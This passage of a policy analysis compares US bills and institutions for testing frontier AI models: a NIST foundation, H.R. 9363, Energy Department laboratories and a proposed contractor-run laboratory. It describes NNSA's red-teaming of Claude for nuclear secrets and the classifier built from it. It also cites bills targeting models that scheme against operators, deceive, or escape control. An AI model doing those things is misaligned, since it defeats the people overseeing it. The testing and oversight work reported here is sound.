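Whoever pays has influence, even though none of these arrangements involves private donors. An agency that has already decided to buy an AI system may not welcome a bad result and may want to keep it to itself. The center could turn down such work more easily if its appropriation covered its basic costs.

### A foundation for NIST

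Private money could reach the center through a nonprofit foundation. The U.S. Senate's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness Act* (2025), or EPIC Act, would create one for all of NIST, the Foundation for Standards and Metrology. It could raise money from companies, philanthropies and individuals, pay for research on benchmarks, support guest researchers and transfer money or equipment to NIST. NIST could give it between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year, and the foundation would have to draw up a plan to support itself within five years.

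The bill has sponsors from both parties but has made little progress. The House Science Committee approved an earlier version in June 2024, but it did not become law, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill to foster public-private partnerships for NIST reintroduced in House, Senate*. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in April 2025. AIP's *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act of 2025* (2025), which tracks the House version, lists nothing after the bill's introduction. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to get it introduced again.

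In an earlier paper on the 2024 bill, the Institute for Progress (IFP) wrote that a foundation could help with AI testing by paying for emergency tests of a new kind of model without waiting for the next appropriation, donating computing, or offering prizes for better benchmarks. According to the paper, foundations at other research agencies have raised an average of $67 for every federal dollar they received. At that rate, a foundation that received $1.25 million from NIST would raise about $84 million, which happens to equal the full cost of IFP's larger center.

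A laboratory should not count on a NIST foundation for that much money. The foundation would serve all of NIST, and the average raised by such foundations includes large medical ones. The foundation for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention raised nearly $600 million early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and a foundation would struggle to raise as much for measurement science. The Institute for Progress itself says that a foundation should not replace appropriations.

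The larger worry is that the donors could be AI companies, which have the money and an obvious interest in how the center tests their models. The bill has several protections against donors' influence. Each year the foundation would have to publish its donors' names and any conditions on their gifts. Its officers, employees and board members could not take part in decisions that affected their own finances, and no Commerce Department employee could vote on the board. The foundation's staff could not give orders to federal employees.

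The bill does not stop a company from giving to a laboratory that tests its products. It requires "appropriate limits" on donors' power to decide how the foundation uses their gifts, but lets the board decide what is appropriate. The first public report would not be due until 18 months after the foundation's creation, and a donor's money might already have paid for several tests by then.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has had a foundation for decades and has run into two kinds of trouble. In 2015 the National Football League backed out of a $16 million commitment to research on brain injuries after NIH chose a researcher the league did not prefer. Investigators found that NIH's choice was sound, but that the foundation's staff had been too hesitant to hold the league to its agreement. In 2018 NIH canceled a $100 million study of moderate drinking because its own employees had colluded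 with industry and hid this from the foundation.

Disclosure would not have prevented either case. A company can influence a laboratory just by being able to stop paying, especially if its gifts fund staff the laboratory could not otherwise afford. The center would run less risk if it took gifts for things it can do without, such as a benchmark prize or extra computing time, and used its appropriation to pay the people who test donors' models.

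## Bills to write the center and its budget into law

The executive branch created the Commerce center, and a commerce secretary could close it without asking Congress. Several bills would change that, and H.R. 9363 has advanced the furthest. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, co-led a bipartisan House task force on AI in the previous Congress. His plan to write the center into law builds on the task force's recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

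### What a law would change

If a law requires the Commerce Department to have a center, the secretary cannot abolish it unless Congress passes another law. This protection is limited, because a secretary who disliked the center could still leave its posts empty, appoint a weak director or request very little money. H.R. 9363 sets no minimum for staff or spending.

Listing the center's duties in law helps protect it from less visible interference. The department can currently rewrite the center's mandate at any time. H.R. 9363 would require the director to evaluate systems from American developers as well as from foreign adversaries. A secretary who then told the center to test only Chinese models would be breaking the law, and members of Congress could raise that at a budget hearing.

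The law would do least for the budget. Appropriators have given the center about $10 million a year without an authorization. They could go on giving it $10 million afterwards, or give it more than the authorized amount. (House rules let members object to spending above an authorized level, but the House often waives them.)

The authorized figure is therefore mostly a bargaining point, and H.R. 9363 sets it oddly low, at $20 million a year, while the Trump administration requested $27 million for 2027. If the bill passed unchanged, opponents of the administration's increase could cite the new law as a reason to stop at $20 million.

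### The text of H.R. 9363

Obernolte introduced the bill, the U.S. House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), on June 18 with three other Republicans and one Democrat, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. A week later the House Science Committee adopted a replacement text, its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). It gives the commerce secretary 60 days after enactment to establish the center inside NIST and three months to appoint a director.

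The bill would name it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name, and bring back the initials CAISI. A statute outranks an executive order, so the September order on "Super Intelligence" could not override that name. The bill's entry for the law's table of contents still has "Standards" instead of "Security".

The center's main job would be to measure the risks that AI systems pose to national and economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The director would also work on defenses against attacks on AI models, such as jailbreaks, tampering and model extraction (copying a model without permission). Other duties would be to help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards, find out whether companies adopt them, and compare American AI with adversaries' AI.

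The center already does much of this. The new parts would be a guaranteed place in any White House process that brings agencies together on AI policy, and the right to send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. This access could help the center considerably, because it is an office within an agency within a department.

The bill would require the center to define which AI systems it covers within 180 days, in coordination with the president's science adviser, the director of national intelligence and others. The U.S. House draft of June 16 used the term "covered frontier system", but the replacement text refers more broadly to systems with implications for national or economic security. A specialized biology model could therefore qualify even if it had no broader abilities.

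Testing would remain voluntary for companies. Developers outside adversary countries could sign agreements for classified or unclassified tests, but the director could not demand a model, write regulations or enforce anything. The center could still test commercially available American models and, as it does now, Chinese models that anyone can download.

The center would need a participating company's consent to publish information the company provided, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the related activity. These protections should make companies more willing to share bad news, but they would also limit regulators. If a developer gave the center records showing that its model could help someone make a nerve agent, a state that wanted to restrict the model could not rely on those records and would have to find the evidence elsewhere.

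The secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. The limit of 15 applies to appointments "under this subsection", which also contains the secretary's general power to hire staff for the center, so a strict reader could take it as a limit on the center's whole staff. Committee members discussed it as a limit on experts, which is almost certainly what the drafters meant.

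The $20 million a year would run from fiscal year 2027 to 2032, for a total of $120 million, with no adjustment for inflation. If prices rose by 3 percent a year, the last $20 million would buy what about $17 million buys in the first year. The section would expire five years after enactment. If the bill became law in December 2026, the section would expire in December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year for which it authorizes money. After that, the center would again exist at the executive branch's discretion.

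### The committee vote and the withdrawn $100 million

The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on June 25 and adopted three amendments that would expand the center's duties. Bill Foster of Illinois added standards for AI agents, Foushee added research on explaining how models work, and George Whitesides of California added a duty to track trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own.

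Members withdrew the amendments that would have given the center more money and staff. Obernolte proposed raising the authorization to $100 million a year and letting the center hire as many technical experts as it needed. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed an amendment on funding and the "reimbursement of loans", which probably concerned the $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund.

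The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, said he supported a higher figure but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities but conceded that nobody could yet know exactly how much it needed. He said the right amount would be clearer when the bill was ready for the House floor. Lofgren said she would have supported the $100 million, FedScoop reported. At a hearing in July, Obernolte again said the center would need close to $100 million.

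Babin's reason is more convincing. Congress does not need an exact cost to authorize an amount, because appropriators decide each year how much of it to provide. Obernolte also already had a figure, since three weeks before the vote he had released a broader draft law that would authorize $100 million a year for the center. IFP's estimate of $84 million for a full program is not far below that. The more likely problem is that a fivefold increase in the authorization would have given some members a reason to oppose a bill that otherwise had no opponents.

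A unanimous committee vote is also a poor predictor of whether a bill will become law. In 2024, Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored a similar bill to create a center for research on the "robustness, resilience and safety" of AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science Space and Technology Committee*. The committee approved it two days after its introduction. AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* lists no later action, and the bill died when that Congress ended. The 2024 bill's official purpose included evaluating the safety of AI systems, while the corresponding phrase in the 2026 bill leaves out safety and mentions only American leadership in research, development and evaluation.

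### The Senate's broader bill

Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* on February 26, 2026, with Democrats Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and Republican Marsha Blackburn as cosponsors. The bill would keep the name the center had then, with "AI" spelled out, and would give NIST's director 90 days to establish the center.

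The Senate bill would make the center more of a standards office than a testing laboratory. The center's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. The bill lists 17 functions, and some are very different from the center's current work, such as developing tools for labeling AI-generated images and text, listing occupations that need trained workers, and studying how the government could use AI against fraud. The center would assess AI systems using public information or information that companies provide voluntarily.

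The list includes safeguards against cyberattacks and the use of AI to develop biological and other weapons. It does not include the regular comparisons of American and foreign models that H.R. 9363 requires, although these are the center's best-known product. A budget of $10 million or even $20 million a year, divided among 17 functions, would leave little for any one of them. A director could also claim to follow the law by citing work on watermarks or job lists while dangerous capabilities went untested. H.R. 9363 better suits a laboratory that tests frontier models.

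The Senate bill would also set up places to test AI with help from the Energy Department's laboratories, share public data for AI research and offer prizes for solving difficult problems. The test program would end after seven years and the prizes after five, according to Congress.wiki, a private website that summarizes bills. The bill would keep China out of international coalitions on AI standards unless it met certain trade conditions, MeriTalk reported.

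### A center in exchange for state laws

On June 4, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a broader proposal, the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), as a 269-page discussion draft. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for the center, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years.

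In place of the state laws, frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish reports on the risks of their models and hire outside auditors. The center would certify the auditors, Cybersecurity Dive reported. This would change the center much more than anything in H.R. 9363, and a company might be more hesitant to volunteer a model to an office that decides who may audit the company.

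There is a reasonable case for the exchange. Developers sell the same models throughout the country, so a rule in one large state can in practice bind them everywhere, and 50 sets of rules could conflict. Few states could afford to test whether a frontier model could help with a biological weapon, and none can easily draw on classified knowledge of such weapons. If companies want uniform rules badly enough to accept audits and a well-funded federal center in return, Congress might pass a law it otherwise could not. Obernolte described the draft as a step toward "a clear federal framework", according to Roll Call.

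The law itself would take powers from the states, but it would only authorize $100 million for the center, which appropriators would still have to provide. If they stayed at $10 million, the center's small staff would have to certify auditors on top of their present work. Companies would still have three years without the state laws, a long time in a field where Z.ai replaced its best model in nine weeks.

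Congress could reduce this risk by delaying preemption until the center has received a set amount of money and certified enough auditors. Companies would then have a reason to lobby for the center's budget. Without such a condition, the center is a weak reason for states to give up their laws, especially since H.R. 9363 would establish it without preempting them.

The exchange also has not won over the groups whose support it would need. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor. One safety group thought it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

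The sponsors have since moved parts of the draft separately. H.R. 9363 covers the center. On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger one. It includes the audits and risk reports and would set uniform national standards to avoid a "patchwork of state regulations", according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). Splitting the draft gives the center's bill a chance to pass without a fight over state laws, but it also removes a popular provision that might have helped the rest of the draft pass.

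### Where the bills stood on December 5, 2026

None of these proposals had become law. The table gives the last known step for each of the three that would establish the center.

| Proposal | Authorized for the center | Last known step |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year | House committee approved it 29–0 on June 25, 2026 |
| Senate bill (S. 3952) | no figure in the center's mission or functions | Young introduced it on February 26, 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee |
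| Obernolte–Trahan draft | $100 million a year | Sponsors released it for discussion on June 4, 2026 |

The June vote was still the latest action on H.R. 9363 in early August, according to the bill-explainer website Modern Action, and there is no sign of a floor vote since. In September, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). But St. George reported that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon (2026, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*). In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, where the Senate bill is waiting, released a separate framework on catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

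With so little time left, the bill's best chance was probably to be added to a larger bill that Congress had to pass, most obviously the annual defense authorization. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which H.R. 9363 would amend, became law as part of the defense authorization for 2021. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) described an attempt to add a different AI measure to the 2027 bill.

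By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the 2027 defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers had not released a final text by December 5, and it was unclear whether it would include the center. The center could also be added to the full-year spending act, which Congress was still negotiating, but there was no sign that the sponsors had secured a place for it there either. Any of these bills that does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, as the 2024 bill did.

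## Alternative hosts: Energy Department laboratories and a new contractor-run laboratory

All three of those proposals would leave the testing of AI models at the Commerce Department. The obvious alternatives are the Energy Department's laboratories and a new laboratory run by a contractor. The Energy Department's laboratories already do some of this testing, and they have classified information, specialists and supercomputers that NIST lacks. The Commerce Department could pay a university or nonprofit to run the new laboratory, which would be exempt from most federal hiring rules but would take a year or two to set up.

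### What the Energy Department laboratories have

The 17 laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), a Senate bill that would have given the laboratories a large AI program. That is more than ten times NIST's whole staff.

Expertise in nuclear weapons is the hardest kind to find outside the Energy Department. US law treats information about the design of these weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a private office. An AI company therefore can't simply hire physicists to write test questions about bombs and grade a model's answers. A grader without a security clearance would not know which answers were right, and one who worked them out would be holding government secrets. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the country's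 nuclear weapons, has people who know the answers and secure rooms where they can discuss them.

The value of this expertise depends on what stops people from building nuclear bombs. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, held workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025. According to its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), the main obstacle is obtaining nuclear material, not learning how to use it. The forum suggests that testing the defenses of nuclear sites may be a better focus than testing models' nuclear knowledge.

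That is a convenient conclusion for AI companies, because it gives much of the work to someone else. It is also plausible. A model could help thieves piece together the layout of a site from public documents, or help them trick its staff, without knowing any weapons physics. But tests for those abilities look much like the hacking tests that the Commerce center already runs. The forum also notes that biology and cybersecurity lack the physical barriers that protect nuclear material. So the Energy Department's greatest advantage may be in the area where AI adds the least danger. (Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos also study biological threats, but they are not the only federal laboratories that do.)

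The laboratories' supercomputers are similarly impressive but only sometimes useful. Lawrence Livermore's El Capitan became the fastest known computer in the world in November 2024. It could run thousands of open-weight models or support research into how models work internally. It would help little with tests of closed American models, which normally run on the companies' own servers.

In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory's supercomputer Venado was running OpenAI's reasoning models on a classified network, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's announcement, *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025). Because the models' weights are on the laboratory's own machine, researchers there could in principle study the models' internal computations, which the Commerce center cannot do through an online service. OpenAI would presumably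 have to agree, and the announced purpose was to speed up national security research, not to examine the models.

### Testing Claude for nuclear secrets

The Energy Department's best-known AI safety work began in April 2024, when NNSA experts started red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet by trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of it. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

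After a year of this, Anthropic and NNSA began to build a defense. Anthropic wanted a classifier, a program that would flag attempts to learn about nuclear weapons in conversations, much as a spam filter flags junk email. Anthropic did not want to give NNSA its users' conversations, and NNSA could not reveal its secrets, so NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy that it could share. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and made up test prompts, and NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly. They repeated this to improve the results.

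In a preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. The test used more than 300 prompts, FedScoop reported.

These figures are better evidence about detection than about false alarms. Since there were no false alarms, every mistake was a missed weapons prompt. Misses were 5.2 percent of the weapons prompts and 3.8 percent of all prompts, so weapons prompts made up about 3.8/5.2, or 73 percent, of the test. If there were 300 prompts, about 219 concerned weapons and 81 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6 percent of harmless prompts would have a 5 percent chance of getting through 81 of them without a false alarm (0.964⁸¹ ≈ 0.05). The test therefore can't rule out a false alarm rate of about 3 percent.

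Even a much lower false-alarm rate would matter, because very few people who talk to Claude about nuclear subjects are building a bomb. If 20 out of 100,000 such conversations were dangerous, the classifier would catch about 19 of them. If it also flagged 1 percent of the rest, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in 54 would be correct.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on real conversations. Events in the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second program, which summarizes groups of flagged conversations, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

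This is a good example of what the Energy Department can add. Its staff supplied the knowledge and checked the answers, the company did the engineering, and the work required no new institution. Anthropic planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it. But Anthropic's account gives results for the classifier and none for the year of red-teaming, so the public does not know how much information Claude could give a bomb maker.

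The partnership was also vulnerable to politics. In early 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to fire weapons without human involvement. President Trump responded by ordering federal agencies to phase out the company's technology within six months. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of Anthropic's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

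It is unclear whether the nuclear testing continued after the review. The order did not end all government testing of the company's models. The Commerce center's assessment of GLM-5.2 that summer included scores for two of them. Still, NNSA could lose access to a leading developer over a dispute unrelated to the tests.

President Biden had tried to make the work permanent. In October 2024 he gave NNSA 120 days to develop a way to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks. The agency was to build and regularly update automated tests, and to give human experts a way to probe models themselves, on both classified and unclassified systems. The deadline fell in February 2025, a month after Biden left office, and there is little public evidence of how far NNSA got.

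### The plan for eight AI centers

Senators Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska introduced the Department of Energy AI Act on July 10, 2024. It would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all, for a program called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology. The yearly authorization would have been about 240 times the Commerce center's appropriation.

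The national laboratories would have competed to host at least eight AI research centers. Each center would have received at least $30 million a year for five to seven years, with a possible five-year extension. It would have had to choose a goal in science, energy or national security and a plan to reach it within seven years.

The bill also provided for a program to evaluate and reduce AI risks, which the energy secretary would have run in consultation with the Commerce Department and the security agencies. The program was to start by cataloging dangers. The Commerce center also works on some of these, such as help with malware or with chemical and biological weapons. Others go beyond that work, including a model's ability to deceive its operator and to act on its own "in ways that conflict with human intentions". The bill also called for research on alignment, which it defined as making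 AI systems behave as people intend. As written, this was closer to what AI safety researchers study than anything in the Commerce center's current mandate.

But most of the money was for other things. The eight centers would have received at least $240 million a year between them, a tenth of the total, mainly to put AI to use. At least another tenth was for education and training. The risk program had no minimum, so its size would have depended on how much the secretary cared about it. The secretary could have made it the largest AI safety program in the world or met the requirement with a small office and a list of risks.

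The Senate's energy committee sent the bill to the full chamber on November 21, 2024, according to U.S. Congress records. By then the sponsors had replaced its text with a new version, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, which kept the eight centers and the risk program but dropped the $2.4 billion and the $30 million minimum. The new version added two risks to the catalog, including a model's vulnerability to hackers who tamper with its data. It also added rules for screening visitors from countries such as China and Russia because of the access laboratories had given foreign citizens. According to the bill's findings, about 40,000 foreign citizens received access in fiscal year 2023, including more than 8,000 from those two countries.

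The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025. A second bill, from September 2024, also failed. It would have provided $300 million a year through 2030, according to *Department of Energy AI Act*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

The Energy Department still has authority to study AI despite these failures. The 2021 defense authorization provides for an AI research program there, with a funding ceiling that rose from $200 million in fiscal year 2021 to $262 million in 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §9461*. The department may also accept money from businesses for the program, as long as it does not favor the donors. The authorized amounts stop after 2025, but appropriators can keep funding the work, as they do for the Commerce center.

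### A compulsory test

Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut want the Energy Department to test AI models whether or not their developers agree, which no American laboratory can do now. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would give the department 90 days to set up a program of classified tests.

The program would cover any system that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Running at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 10,000 chips would need about 116 days to do that many. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights. Anyone who released a covered model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

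The testers would look for signs that a model might escape control, scheme against its operators or help an enemy make weapons. They would try to break its safeguards with methods at least as good as those of real attackers, and give the developer a formal report. The energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight within 360 days and update the recommendation every year. The secretary would also have to prepare options for preventing or managing "artificial superintelligence", possibly including nationalization.

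The bill requires developers to participate in testing but does not require their models to pass. A company that cooperated could apparently release a model even if it performed very badly. In practice, the obstacle to release might be delay, because the bill does not say how long a test may take or whether a developer has to wait for the result.

The computing threshold would also become a worse measure of danger over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A model just under the threshold in 2028 could be more dangerous than one over it in 2025. A small model specialized in biology might never reach it. The secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a law approving it. H.R. 9363 avoids this problem by letting the Commerce center define which systems it covers.

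The definition of losing control is broad enough to include a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which most chatbots do in ordinary use. The testers would need to decide quickly which failures were serious, or their reports would be full of trivial ones.

The bill also authorizes no money. The department would have to use its existing resources to build a program with enough skilled attackers and secure computers to test every leading American model. A shortage of testers matters more when testing is compulsory, because companies could fairly complain about having to wait.

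Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee became the bill's third sponsor in March 2026. She sits on the Senate Commerce Committee, where the bill is waiting. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), this might be enough to get it a hearing, but opposition from the AI industry could still stop it. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* listed no action since the bill went to the committee in September 2025.

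### Putting the two departments together

The TEST AI Act is more modest. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico and four colleagues introduced it on May 7, 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025). Under the bill, NIST would run a pilot program to develop measurement standards for the AI systems that federal agencies use, and would coordinate with the Energy Department on places to test them. Senator Durbin's office (2025) said the bill would write into law the two agencies' existing collaboration on evaluating AI models.

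A working group would have a year to produce a public strategy. NIST would then have to build the test sites and demonstrate the standards within two years. This schedule is slow for AI, but it suits measurement research better than tests of the latest model.

Four of the five sponsors lead the Senate's national laboratory caucus, and all four represent states with a national laboratory. This gives the Energy Department an advantage as a host. Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Argonne and Idaho each employ thousands of voters, and senators defend them in every budget. The Commerce center has no such constituency. That support has not been enough to advance the bill, which PolicyRisk's *TEST AI Act of 2025* still listed as introduced in July 2026. Both this bill and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress does not pass them.

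### The Genesis Mission's money

While these bills were pending, the Energy Department received substantial funding for AI through the Genesis Mission. In December 2025, it announced more than $320 million in awards to advance "AI for science", according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). The awards were intended to start work on a platform meant to double the productivity of American science and engineering.

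Some of this came from the tax and budget law of July 2025. The law gave the department $150 million through 2026 to develop AI models with industry, according to *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The $150 million may be part of the $320 million, so adding them could count the same money twice.

There appears to be no public figure for how much of the Genesis Mission's money goes to safety. Even a small share could matter, since about 3 percent of $320 million would equal the Commerce center's whole appropriation for a year. But the mission's stated purpose is to use AI, not to find out what is wrong with it, so it is almost certainly a mistake to count the $320 million as federal spending on AI safety.

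The program may create its own demand for safety work. Darío Gil, the undersecretary for science, said the department was already deploying AI agents across its laboratories and working toward a broader network of them (Dille, 2026, *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*). Given the attack on Hugging Face, a department that gives agents access to laboratory systems has a strong reason to study how they misbehave. Publishing that research could also help other users of agents.

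### A National AI Laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, would rather create a new laboratory. Its paper *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a contractor-run federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) for AI.

The laboratory would develop measurement methods that predict how well AI models will do on real tasks, and help turn those methods into international standards. It would look for backdoors, jailbreaks and leaks of sensitive data in both foreign and American models. It would do longer-term research on interpretability and on keeping AI systems under control, partly because good researchers want to work on such problems. It would also advise the department on which models and chips might need export controls.

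That last job fits badly with the others. A developer may be less willing to volunteer a model for safety testing if the same laboratory helps decide whether the company can sell it abroad. The Commerce Department could give the export work to a separate team that does not see what developers share for testing, but developers would have to trust that the teams were separate.

FAS describes two sizes for the new laboratory. The smaller one would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost "a few tens of millions of dollars per year", about as much as the cybersecurity FFRDC that MITRE runs for NIST. FAS gives no budget for the full laboratory but compares it to the Software Engineering Institute, a defense FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University that has about 700 staff and spends about $130 million a year.

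The comparison overestimates how many staff the laboratory could employ. It implies a budget of about $186,000 per person for all costs, including salaries and electricity. IFP's plan for an expanded Commerce center comes to about $454,000 per person. At that rate, $130 million would pay for about 286 people, or fewer if the laboratory paid the higher salaries that are the main reason for creating it.

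Federal rules allow a new FFRDC only if existing organizations cannot meet the need equally well, and they set other conditions. The department must have enough experts of its own to judge the laboratory's work, and must expect to provide reasonably steady funding. The operator must be autonomous, or a clearly separate part of a larger organization. The department would also have to publish at least three notices over 90 days and ask for comments, and the White House budget office would review the plan.

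It is disputed whether existing organizations can meet the need. FAS argues that the Software Engineering Institute works for the military, that MITRE's center works on cybersecurity, and that laboratories such as Los Alamos mostly use AI for scientific discovery. These points are fair, but an agency usually finds it easier to expand an existing laboratory's work than to create a new laboratory.

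The new laboratory could not replace the Commerce center, because the government would still need in-house experts. FAS wants the center to set standards and policy and to oversee the contractor, while the laboratory does most of the research. The two would exchange information and sometimes staff. FAS cites a panel's advice that a good sponsor sets only "the what" and lets the laboratory decide "the how". NASA works roughly this way with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages. For example, NASA decided to send a new rover to Mars, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory built and operated it.

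A contract does not guarantee that kind of freedom. FAS acknowledges that after complaints about how the Energy Department managed its laboratories, the department tightened its oversight, which led to new complaints about micromanagement.

Start-up time is the plan's biggest weakness. FAS says that recent FFRDCs took 12 to 18 months to go from first notice to full operation, but its own example suggests longer. NIST gave notice of the cybersecurity center on April 22, 2013, and awarded the contract to MITRE 17 months later, on September 24, 2014. MITRE still had work to do before the center was fully operating. If the Commerce Department gave notice of an AI laboratory in January 2027 and moved at the same speed, it would choose an operator in about June 2028.

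### Comparing the three

The table compares the hosts as they stood in December 2026. The last column is partly a guess, because nobody has written the contract.

| | Commerce center at NIST | Energy Department laboratories | New FFRDC for Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Federal pay scale, with some exceptions | Contractors set pay at 16 of the 17 | Contractor would set pay |
| Classified access | Relies heavily on other agencies | Excellent, especially on nuclear weapons | Would have to clear staff and obtain secure rooms |
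| Computing | Rents cloud servers | Among the world's fastest machines, but shared with other work | Would have to buy or rent |
| Speed | Already tests models within weeks of release | Sites and staff exist, but a full testing program does not | Probably 17 months or more to a contract, then hiring |
| Openness | Publishes methods and some results, if officials allow it | Weapons laboratories keep much of their work secret; others publish freely | Could publish as far as its contract allowed |
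| Independence | Managers answer to political appointees | Contractor gives some distance, but the department controls the money | Same, with Commerce as sponsor and main customer |
| Conflicts of interest | Also has to promote American AI | Also uses the companies' models and works with them | Operator may have ties to AI companies; may advise on export controls |

The best host depends on which job Congress most wants done. Tests of whether a model can explain how to build a nuclear weapon belong at the Energy Department, because nobody else can grade the answers. NIST is well suited to publishing comparisons of Chinese and American models, because it is used to explaining its methods in public. Long-term research on backdoors would suit an FFRDC, where researchers could earn more than federal employees without having to help sell a product.

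Critics of the Commerce center can argue against giving it more work because after three years it still has only about $10 million and hires slowly, and because its staff were reporting to the White House by November 2026. Congress can change the center's funding and hiring rules in a single bill, which is quicker than founding a laboratory. The center also already has working tests and agreements with the main developers. Neither advantage addresses political control, since more money would not make the center freer to publish a result that officials disliked.

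The Energy Department would have a conflict of interest as host, because it would be judging products it depends on. It works with AI companies, runs OpenAI's models on a classified supercomputer and wants AI agents throughout its laboratories. A finding that one of those models was unsafe would embarrass the people who had chosen it. The Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the department, had a similar conflict. It both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics thought the promotion had weakened the regulation.

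Defenders can answer that a user has different interests from a seller. A backdoor in a model on a weapons laboratory's network would harm the laboratory, so it has good reason to look for one. Congress could also remove much of the conflict of interest by putting the testers in a different laboratory from the one that uses the model, giving them their own budget and requiring them to report to Congress. This would do little about secrecy, which is a problem because hospitals, companies and other countries are supposed to use the work.

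The new FFRDC might spend its first two years on contracts, clearances and recruitment, while taking experts and money from a Commerce center that is short of both. FAS's smaller version is a reasonable answer. A few dozen researchers could start with backdoors and measurement methods, which will still need work in 2029, and leave urgent tests of new models to the Commerce center. The Commerce Department might save more time by asking MITRE's cybersecurity center to take on some of the security research in the meantime. FAS would want a clear boundary between the two, since critics often complain that FFRDCs drift beyond their original purpose. But the department could at least learn whether a contractor can recruit the right people before paying for a new laboratory.

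## Hiring and paying the researchers

The Commerce center has very few people to do this research. NIST does not seem to publish a headcount, but other figures suggest the center had about 30 people in mid-2026. The Star reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had roughly 100 employees that May. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from that summer, put the British staff at more than three times the center's, which implies the center had at most about 33 people. The estimate is rough because another count gave the British institute more than 100 technical staff alone.

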